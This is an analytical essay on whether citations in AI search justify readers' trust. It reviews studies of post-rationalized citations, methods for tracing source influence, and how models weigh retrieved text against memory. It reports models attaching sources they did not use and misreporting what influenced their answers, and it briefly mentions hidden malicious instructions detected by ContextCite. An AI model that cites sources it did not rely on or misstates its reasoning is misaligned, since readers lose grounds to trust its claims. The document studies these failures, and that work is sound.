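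Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points, with no significant difference between one citation and five. Trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which was still about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence for this is weak. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 0.13-point difference could be chance.

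*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on a large, representative sample of the US population. Links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search, even when they were incorrect or invented. On average, participants still trusted AI search less than ordinary search.

Ding and colleagues also recorded whether participants checked citations by moving the mouse over a link's number to see its address. Participants did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. This is a much weaker check than reading the page, since an address can show that an answer about the Moon cites a cooking site but not that a newspaper has the wrong year. Participants gave lower ratings to answers they checked, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted. Uncovering a random link did not measurably lower their trust in later answers.

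Even the "relevant" citations in this experiment had no influence on the answers. The participants had no way to know that the website first got an answer from GPT-4, then searched Google for pages that matched it.

### What justifies a reader who does not check

A reader's justification for believing a claim is separate from the system's. Suppose a model writes, based on the archive entry, that the Marren footbridge opened in 1934. The claim rests on good evidence, but a reader who doesn't open the entry has only the model's statement that it exists and gives that year. Conversely, if a model writes 1931 from memory and adds a link to the newspaper article, a reader who opens the article gains some evidence for 1931 that the model didn't use.

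Most readers are in the first position, so whatever justifies them has to come from somewhere other than the cited page.

#### The system's track record

People rely on train timetables and pharmacists without checking them, because these are usually right. A reader could rely on a search product for the same reason. Let $s$ be the share of its citations that support their claims, $r$ the probability that a claim is true if its source supports it, and $u$ the probability that a claim is true if its source doesn't. The probability that a cited claim is true is then

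$$P(\text{true}) = u + s\,(r - u)$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.5, both invented values. At the 89% support rate from the general audit, a claim has a probability of about 0.86 of being true, close to the 0.9 a reader would get by opening the page and finding the claim there. At the 56.7% rate from the health audit, the probability is about 0.73. A reader with a trivial question could reasonably accept 0.86, but a parent deciding whether a child needs a doctor shouldn't accept 0.73.

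If $r$ and $u$ are equal, $s$ drops out of the formula, and a good record of citing accurately is no evidence that the claims are true. In the health audit, accuracy was unrelated to support, which suggests that $r$ and $u$ may be equal. But the audit compared whole Overviews, and the averages might hide a link between accuracy and support in individual statements.

Whether the reader has to know the record depends on the theory of justification. For a reliabilist, a dependable process justifies the belief even if the reader has never thought about the process. But the reader's process could be described as "believing AI Overviews", "believing AI Overviews about health" or "believing long AI Overviews about a sick child", and these have very different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and the two audits of the same product illustrate it.

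Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people who can't evaluate a claim for themselves have reflective knowledge of it only if they consistently evaluate how reliable their sources are. Few readers could meet this condition from their own experience. Someone who sees 1,000 summaries, opens a cited page for 1% of them, and checks one claim on each page will check ten claims. If 11% of claims lack support, they will find about one unsupported claim. Ten checks are far too few to distinguish a system that fails 11% of the time from one that fails 2% or 25% of the time.

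People also don't always adjust their trust when they find errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants reported that experience with hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, while 31% described a significant loss. Unchanged trust is reasonable for someone who already expected errors, as some participants evidently did. But to justify their trust by a system's track record, most readers would have to rely on published audits, and few will have read any.

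#### Other people's checks

Readers of a printed encyclopedia seldom look up its sources either, but they can expect that somebody has, even if checking is rare. If 500 people read the same paragraph and each has a 1% chance of opening the source, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. That person can write to the editor, and a correction helps everyone.

The argument requires people to read the same text, and users of AI Overviews often don't. Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same query on different days. Only 0.06% of the pairs had identical wording, and 0.24% cited the same set of pages. Someone who checked the answer about the footbridge yesterday may have seen different text and sources from those shown today. These were trending queries, for which the news changes, so answers about a bridge from the 1930s may be more stable. The comparison also didn't cover searches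 made on the same day, when two people may see the same text.

A check also helps other readers only if the person who finds the mistake can get it fixed. Courts have a procedure for this, and judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases cited in a filing, but nobody has the job of checking most chatbot answers. According to *GauntletScore*, a public database listed 2,292 cases with invented or suspect AI content by November 2026. Someone caught those errors, but only after a lawyer or another party had submitted them to a court.

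Developers could have models check citations for readers. Zyskind's results suggest that current models would catch most overstatements about cited papers, and the experiment by Rao and colleagues shows that they can remove most dead links. A reader who knew that a product ran such checks, and how well they worked, would have good reason to trust its citations without opening them, but the reader can't learn this from the citations alone.

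#### The citation by itself

A human author who cites a source risks losing the trust of readers who find that it doesn't support the claim. This risk gives authors a reason to cite honestly and readers some reason to trust a citation they haven't opened. The risk is much smaller for a system whose users open a cited page in 1% to 3% of searches and keep trusting the system after seeing an irrelevant link.

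The presence of a citation supports a claim only if true claims are more likely to have one than false claims. If a system adds a link to nearly every sentence, this likelihood ratio is close to 1, so people are mistaken to place extra trust in invented citations.

A non-reductionist could reply that the presumption in favor of testimony makes such evidence unnecessary. But even if this presumption extends to chatbots, defeaters override it, and the audit results are one. A reader who has learned that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements about health can no longer believe such statements by default. On this view, a reader can lose justification by learning more about the product, since readers who have never heard of the audits keep the presumption.

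A reader can open the cited page to see whether it supports the claim, but a reader who doubts the year 1931 and then finds it in the newspaper article will probably stop doubting it. The reader would discover the mistake only by looking for a source that the model didn't cite.

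## Citing a source without having used it

A reader who finds 1931 in the newspaper article knows that the article supports the model's claim, but not whether the model got the year from it. The second premise of the argument for evidence-based assertion requires that it did.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The system retrieved the source.
2. The source supports the statement.
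3. The source causally influenced the statement.

Citation scores such as ALCE's test only the second condition. A citation is post-rationalized when a model attaches it to a claim the model would have made without that source, so it can meet the first two conditions but fail the third.

Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a model states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, with two documents in its prompt. The first gives Berlin as the capital and the second praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model generated the answer from memory and then searched for a document that matched it, the text is the same, but the citation is post-rationalized. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both post-rationalized and wrong. Wallat and colleagues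 think a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

They admit that "causally influenced" is abstract, so they derive two testable consequences. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or take it from another source. If someone adds irrelevant material to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

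### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second consequence on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions and the passages from Wikipedia. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
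3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for that statement.

Suppose the model answers that a footbridge opened in 1934 and cites an archive entry. A researcher could add "1934" to the end of a page about a fish market and ask again. If the model now cites the fish market page for the opening year, it has chosen the page because it contains the number, even though the number there has nothing to do with the bridge.

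When the researchers planted the statement in a random document, Command R+ cited that document for it in 12% of cases. This rose to 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the model didn't repeat the statement. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized.

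Cohere's recommended procedure may have contributed to this result. It has Command R+ write an answer without citations and then write it again with them, so the model always adds citations to a finished text, although the documents are in the prompt throughout.

### A repetition with a control

The 57% figure also has no baseline. A model might have cited some of the altered documents on the second run even without the planted text. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control for this. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and planted four consecutive words from each cited sentence.

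In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to another of the five passages in the prompt, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, even though the Ledger passage was still there.

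The control is a run with the same passages but without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan subtract its result from the raw rate:

$$\text{Attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{control})$$

In the main version of the test, the researchers planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The control rate is then zero almost by definition, because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model, set to always pick its most probable next token, writes the original answer again. When they instead swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate, which was only 17 in 7,625.

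The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in the answer 79% to 90% of the time. That rate isn't evidence of post-rationalization, because without the planted words the model cited the passage 100% of the time, since the researchers had chosen it for having a citation. When they counted only citations for the sentence the planted words came from, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

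Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
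| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a small effect could have been missed. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since the rewards depended on the final answer (and, for R-Search, on steps in the search), so agents lost no reward for a wrong citation. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search. An agent that has chosen its own sources might cite them differently.

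These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the gap doesn't show that newer or smaller models cite more faithfully, because the studies used different models, prompts, planted text and counting methods. The low rate on RAGTruth suggests that the documents also affect the result.

### What a moved citation shows

The planting test shows that a few copied words can be enough to change which source the model cites, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have produced the actor's name from its training. It may also have taken the name from the Ledger passage both times and cited the wrong source the second time. If so, the claim rests on good evidence and only the citation is wrong.

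Khan and Bhuyan mention another possible explanation, that the model was simply following instructions. Their prompt told it to use only the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the words of the claim after they were planted there. The prompt also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite both places if it found the words in two, or omit the citation if it answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation.

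A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the source, either. A model could answer every question from memory, choose the passage that best supports each answer, and never cite a passage because of the planted words. It would pass the test even though all its citations were post-rationalized. The true share of post-rationalized citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%. Wallat and colleagues also caution that their test assumes the planted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

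### Removing the source

Researchers can test more directly whether a source influenced a claim by removing the source. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question along with a piece of information that points to a certain answer, then ask the question four times without that information. If the model gives that answer with the information but at most once without it, they call the information influential. If the model gives the answer at least three times without the information, or didn't give it with the information, they call the information non-influential. They leave out cases in between.

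If the model would answer 1931 with or without the newspaper article, the article is non-influential and a citation to it is post-rationalized. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still have relied on a non-influential source internally.

Zhou and colleagues used this test to find out whether models can report what influenced them. Eleven leading models had to end each answer by naming whatever information it depended on, or "none". In this part of the study, the information was a suggestion from the user, not a retrieved passage. The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions a model acknowledged and the share of non-influential ones it left out. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% but also credited 65%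 of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Language models may more often give passages too much credit than too little. When Zhou and colleagues gave an untrained open model, Qwen3-8B, science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer, it attributed its answers to the passages even when, by the removal test, they had not mattered, which is a form of post-rationalization.

Training can largely correct the problem. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, changing only the final line so that it correctly stated the influence measured by the removal test. The models then scored 0.85 to 0.90 on user suggestions. On the science passages, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Models can therefore learn to report fairly accurately whether a source affected their answer, but commercial models don't do this reliably by default.

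A removal test can also reveal sources that the model used but didn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the test set lists as evidence, so an ordinary citation check would have given it a perfect score. But when the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. This is a single example, and a change in the citations alone is weak evidence that a document contributed to the answer.

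### ContextCite

Removing one source at a time can miss an influence when two sources contain the same information, as the newspaper article and the blog post do.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations of sentences instead. For each combination, they measure the probability the model assigns to its original statement. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it is removed, and let $f(v)$ be the resulting probability. The method then fits a simple equation to the measurements:

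$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \;\approx\; b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score for sentence $i$, and a high score means the sentence helped produce the statement. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which allows it to work with few measurements. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Suppose the archive entry is always in the prompt. The model assigns 1931 a probability of 0.95 if the prompt also contains the article, the blog post or both, and 0.3 if it contains neither. Removing only the article or only the blog post has no effect. But a quarter of the random combinations lack both, which lowers the log-odds by about 3.8. The equation splits this difference between the two sources, giving each a weight of about 1.9. It correctly gives both some credit, but wrongly predicts that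 removing just one would make 1931 less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to become less accurate when many sources repeat the same information.

Tests on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, showed that the method finds sentences that influence a model's statement. Removing its highest-scoring sentences reduced the statement's probability more than removing the sentences with the highest attention weights or those most similar to the statement. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a text and the model followed them, the method ranked the instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

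Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the sentences the method scored as most influential than when it saw the whole text. This fits the paper's hypothesis that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that produced it don't support it.

If the model already knows a fact and doesn't rely on the text, ContextCite assigns low scores even to sentences in the text that state the fact outright. This is the correct result for a method designed to identify causes, but the method can miss indirect influence. If the model writes "The bridge opened in 1934. It is 92 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so the archive entry may get no credit for the age. The analysis also takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, so a developer may hesitate to run it on every query.

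### Looking inside the network

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines what leads a model to write a citation. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The model could usually answer either way, but it was supposed to cite the document only if it was relevant. The researchers then copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the likelihood that the model would begin a citation.

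The decision to cite the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal activity at the word "Uganda" in the question indicated that the word had also appeared in the document, and copying that activity was enough to restore or remove the citation. The researchers had expected the model's representation of the answer, Kampala, to be crucial, since a faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at its answer, but it was not among the strongest influences.

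If this holds more widely, a passage that mentions the Marren footbridge would be a good candidate for a citation mainly because the question also mentions it. The newspaper article, the blog post and the archive entry would all qualify, whichever one the model had used. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with one document at a time. They also didn't trace how it produced its answers, so they can't rule out that the two processes share parts of the network.

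Models seem to retain some information about where an answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models questions along with a one-sentence document, then asked whether each answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Between the two questions, they altered the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text for later use.

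Removing the document from the cache, or replacing it with another, never changed the model's report of where its answer came from. A model that had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" still reported that the answer came from the document after the document was gone. But when the researchers replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from a run with the same question and answer but a different document, the report always changed to match that run. So the models relied on traces left from when they answered, rather than rereading the document, to report where the answer came from.

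These traces may not record what the model used. When given a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" and credited the document. They also answered "Paris" when given an irrelevant document, so by Zhou and colleagues' test the first document had made no difference. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the traces might only record that a supporting document was available. They also selected runs in which the models gave the expected answers and reports, so their perfect success rate does not measure how accurate such reports are.

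### Recalling first and looking it up afterwards

People also cite sources for things they already know. A historian may write from memory that the footbridge opened in 1934, then find the entry in the archive and cite it. We don't consider this dishonest, and her readers can use the citation just as well as if she had started with the archive. On this view, a post-rationalized citation is good as long as the source supports the claim.

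For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend writing the answer first and adding citations afterwards, because this supplies more of the citations an answer needs. On ALCE's questions, their most advanced method of this kind provided 75% of the expected citations and scored 42% for correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for its counterpart that cited while writing.

But the historian would change the year if the entry gave 1936. Once she has checked it, her claim rests partly on the entry, even though it began in her memory. Some AI systems can do this too. Schreieder and colleagues describe one, PURR, which searches for evidence about a finished statement and uses a small model to revise the statement to fit that evidence. If such a system drafted 1931, found the archive entry and changed the year to 1934, its citation would be faithful. Wallat and colleagues consider citations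 added afterwards unfaithful by design, which is right for systems that leave the draft alone but too strict for systems that correct it.

A system that only looks for pages that agree with its draft doesn't check anything in the historian's sense. Its citations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because it can often find a supporting page for a false claim. Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true, and a search finds a supporting page for 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The probability that a claim is true, given that the search found a page, is

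$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.60} \approx 0.79$$

So finding a page raises the probability only from 70% to about 79%. These figures are invented, but 60% is plausible. In the earlier example, the newspaper had a 10% chance of printing 1931 if the bridge had opened in another year. If the system can search nine such sources, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly gives 1931 is $1 - 0.9^9$, or about 61%. If someone instead chose the newspaper before knowing which year it gave, and it gave 1931, the likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the probability from 70% to 93%.

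The system's memory and the page it retrieves may not be independent either. A model that has memorized 1931 probably learned it from text on the web, perhaps from the newspaper or the blog itself. The false claims that models memorize may therefore be the ones for which a supporting page is easiest to find.

A failed search is more informative. With the same figures, a claim for which the search finds nothing has only a 23% probability of being true. A system that removed or flagged such claims would be valuable to its users. But if it cites the closest match instead, or leaves the claim in the answer without comment, users lose most of this information.

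The defense is strongest for readers who open the page and can judge it. Someone who finds that the source is a council register has better evidence than the 79% suggests, because registers seldom get such dates wrong. But few readers open the page, and those who do won't see the sources that the system skipped because they disagreed with the draft.

### Designs that make the model use its sources

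Instead of testing afterwards whether a source influenced the answer, developers can build the answer out of the sources. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the writing into three steps. The model first copies out relevant extracts from the documents, then groups them into one set for each planned sentence, and finally writes the sentences one at a time. If $C_{i+1}$ is the next set of extracts and $s_{1:i}$ are the sentences so far, the model chooses the next sentence to maximize

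$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i},\, C_{i+1})$$

The extracts then serve as the sentence's citation. In the footbridge example, the model might copy the clerk's line about the opening and write its sentence from that line.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary citing, in which the model adds citations as it writes, using Google's Gemini for both. On questions that needed long answers, an automatic checker found support for 78.7% of sentences with the full method and 89.3% with a version that combined the last two steps, compared with 49.8% for ordinary citing. The cited text averaged 65 tokens per sentence with the full method and 48 with the combined version, compared with 2,153 for ordinary citing, and people needed less than half as much effort to check the facts. Ordinary citing did better when summarizing several news articles, with 88.7% of sentences supported, compared with 79.5%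 for the full method and 72.8% for the combined version.

These scores still measure support, not influence. The design makes influence likely, but when writing, the model also has the text around the extracts as input and can still draw on its memory. It could copy the clerk's line and still write 1931, though a checker should at least notice the mismatch.

*GenerationPrograms* (2025) records the steps more explicitly. The model writes a small program that produces the answer from particular source sentences, so a reader can see which sentences went into each part. The method can also be applied to a finished text, by writing a program that would reproduce it. Used this way, it scored 47.4 out of 100 for identifying the right source sentences, compared with 7.8 for the next-best method. But the model may not have produced the text that way, so these citations have the same weakness as others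 added afterwards.

The strictest design builds the answer entirely from extracts copied word for word from the sources. VerbatimRAG, the system behind *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), works this way. Every statement in such an answer comes from the source beside it, so the citations can't be post-rationalized in the usual way. However, the model can only relay what others wrote. It could show a reader the harbor log and the archive entry, but it couldn't state that the town had no crossing for two years.

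Even with this design, a model's memory can affect what the user sees, because the model may still select the extracts. A model that learned 1931 during training could select the reporter's sentence and leave out the clerk's. The extract would be genuine and the citation accurate, but the year shown to the user would have depended on the model's memory.

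## When retrieved text should override the model's memory

A model that has memorized 1931 as the year the bridge opened and then reads the clerk's entry for 1934 has a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between a passage and its memory. The term also covers disagreements between passages, which raise the separate problem of comparing sources. Whether memory should count depends on what the user asked. If the user uploads the newspaper article and asks which year it gives for the opening, the model should answer 1931, even if it has excellent evidence for 1934. If the user asks when the bridge opened, they want the true year, and the article and the model's memory are both only evidence.

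Models often answer a question about the world as if it were about the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an example from *Task Matters* (2025). On questions that called for its own knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

*After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists four cases for questions about the world. If the model's memory and the retrieved passage are both right, the model should use both. If only one is right, it should follow that one, and if neither is, it should decline to answer. These rules are hard to dispute, but a model can't apply them directly, because it would already have to know the answer to tell which case it is in. It therefore needs a rule based on probabilities.

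### The Bayesian rule

Suppose the bridge can only have opened in 1931 or 1934. The model's memory gives 1931 a probability $m$ of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for 1934. The council archive gives the right year with a probability $r$ of 0.95. Once the model has read the clerk's entry for 1934, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(1934 \mid \text{entry}) = \frac{(1-m)\,r}{(1-m)\,r + m\,(1-r)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.83$$

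The model's memory favors 1931 by 4 to 1, but the entry's likelihood ratio favors 1934 by 19 to 1, so the model should drop its memorized year.

With only two possible answers, the rule simplifies to following the document if and only if $r$ is greater than $m$. A source that is right 70% of the time would raise the probability of 1934 from 0.2 to only 0.37, so the model should keep answering 1931, but with much less confidence.

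With more possible years, the archive's entry would count for more. If the clerk's mistakes fell evenly on nine wrong years, 1934 would rise to about 0.98. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the general rule in logarithms. When a source gives answer $v$, the log-odds of $v$ against another answer $y$ should rise by

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} \;-\; \log \nu(v \mid y)$$

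where $\nu(v \mid y)$ is the chance that a mistaken source gives $v$ when the truth is $y$. The rarer this particular mistake is, the stronger the evidence. If the clerk's handwritten 1 looks like a 4, then 1934 is just what a misread 1931 would look like, and the extra support disappears.

### When memory and the document share a source

The calculation treats the model's memory and the archive as independent, but the model may have learned from the same text. Suppose everything it learned about the bridge came from a garbled copy of the clerk's entry. Its 0.8 for 1931 was then a guess about what the entry contained. Reading the entry replaces that guess, so memory no longer affects the calculation. If the two years were equally likely to begin with, 1934 now has a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.83.

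Shared sources do more harm when memory and a passage agree. If the prompt also includes the newspaper article, with its earlier likelihood ratio of 6, a model that counts its memory and the article separately gets odds of 4 × 6 = 24 to 1 for 1931. The archive entry reduces these to 24 to 19, so the model answers 1931 with a probability of 0.56. But if its memory came from that article, the model has counted the same evidence twice. The article's ratio should replace the odds from memory, not multiply them. The odds for 1931 are then 6 to 19, so the model should answer 1934, with a probability of 0.76.

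*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) traces each report to its roots, the distinct pieces of evidence it rests on, and shows the general rule that a report with no new root should leave the probability unchanged. Two roots from the same source both count, but they aren't fully independent because both depend on that source's reliability.

A model has no record of where it learned something, so it can't apply this rule precisely to its own memory. Kawada and Kellis gave nine open models arithmetic problems, where the truth is certain, along with a wrong answer that supposedly came from a tool or a user. The wrong answer was either the model's own most common mistake on that problem or another number that was off by a similar amount. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong numbers 6.4% of the time. Part of this gap is reasonable,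 because an answer that was already more probable should end up more probable. But the gap also means that a source is most likely to mislead a model when it contains the same mistakes the model makes, as web pages from the model's own training data would.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether models rely too much on their memory or too little. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one. By Jeripity Venkata's count, models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In one family of models, ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones relied more on memory.

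Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made passages unconvincing, since the altered text might call London the capital of the USA but still place the Washington Monument there. They instead had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting the false answers, and models then followed the passage about 96% of the time. But when the prompt contained one passage that agreed with the model's memory and one that didn't, the models tended to give the answer from memory.

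*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also included cases where the document was right and the model wrong, because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly if all the documents were false. Its 1,294 questions covered subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed it 90% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 31%. Models accepted a false answer less often the further it was from the truth.

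Jeripity Venkata argues that these experiments put models in three situations. If a model gets only a document and a question, the document's coherence matters most. If the model's own answer is also under consideration, the outcome depends on how well it learned the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction outweighs everything else.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and wrote a one-sentence document with a wrong answer for each. Five models got the sentence and the question together. In another version, they answered the question first, and the user then sent the sentence as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models gave the document's answer.

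| Model | Document and question only | Model answered first, obscure subject | Model answered first, well-known subject | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

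When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five gave its answer every time.

A standard retrieval system puts the passages and the question into one prompt, as in the first column of figures. In this setup, memory has almost no effect for most models, even on famous subjects, whereas under the Bayesian rule a well-learned fact should be harder to override. The last column shows that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini can resist a document, although by default they usually defer to it. A search agent that drafts an answer before it searches may behave more like the middle columns. But telling GPT-5.5 in the prompt what it had answered earlier made no difference (it still followed the document 98.2% of the time). The earlier answer had an effect only when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn.

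The percentages aren't error rates, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so a model that accepted a false sentence was often replacing one wrong answer with another. Every document was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a model follows accurate documents more readily than inaccurate ones. The claim about coherence rests on the contrast between the older studies, because Jeripity Venkata didn't vary how well the documents were written.

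### What tips a model toward memory or the document

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, looked for what decides whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt when the two conflict. They tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the memorized answer 30% of the time for capitals, 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters.

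Some of the factors that affect whether a model relies on its memory make sense. Larger models, which have learned more facts, relied on memory more often (rank correlation 0.53). Of the 31 models, 17 relied on memory more often for countries that people write about more. The largest, Qwen3-32B, did not, perhaps because it has learned all the capitals well. Replacing the bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, typically by 19 percentage points.

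Factors unrelated to evidence also affect whether a model relies on its memory or the supplied text. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, but it gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Stating the false capital twice instead of once led every Pythia model to accept it in 85% to 97% of prompts, although repetition adds no new evidence. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 12.7 points on average, and one line of Ministral models rely on it more, by 20.9 points. Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the usual chat format, so the exact figures may not apply to products.

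Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found the same mixture when they presented false claims to 18 models in 19 different styles. Models rightly discounted claims that contained "might" or reported what someone's brother believed. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and a tone suited to small children were especially persuasive.

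Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight models give their memory overall. Bayes' rule gives memory a weight of 1, meaning its log-odds carry over in full. In the nine models that did arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, memory's odds of 4 to 1 for 1931 shrink to about 1.7 to 1. A source that is right 70% of the time would then raise the probability of 1934 to 0.57 instead of 0.37, and the model would switch years on evidence too weak to justify it. In every model, memory's weight was lower when the number came from a tool than when a user stated it. This is a bad sign for search agents, which receive passages as tool output.

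### Always following the document

One policy is to ignore memory and always give the document's answer. This keeps every claim attributable to a document, and the developer can correct an answer by correcting the document. For events after the model's training ended, the policy discards nothing, because the model has no memory of them.

Kawada and Kellis also provide some support for a similar policy. They compared always showing the model a source's answer with showing it only when that would help. For a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise narrowly wrong, always showing the answer lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, while never showing it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. The models could still reject the answer, so this doesn't quite test a policy of always following the source.

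A policy of always following retrieved documents fails when the document is wrong and the model would have been right. In May 2024, Google's AI summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, based on a forum joke and a satirical article. A model that follows this policy bases its claims on documents, as the second premise of the argument for evidence-based assertion requires. But it doesn't meet the third premise, because it doesn't respond to how reliable the documents are, so the relay view describes it well.

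Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that no fixed policy can be best everywhere. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that are right, and let $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ be a policy's average scores with right and wrong documents. Its overall score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

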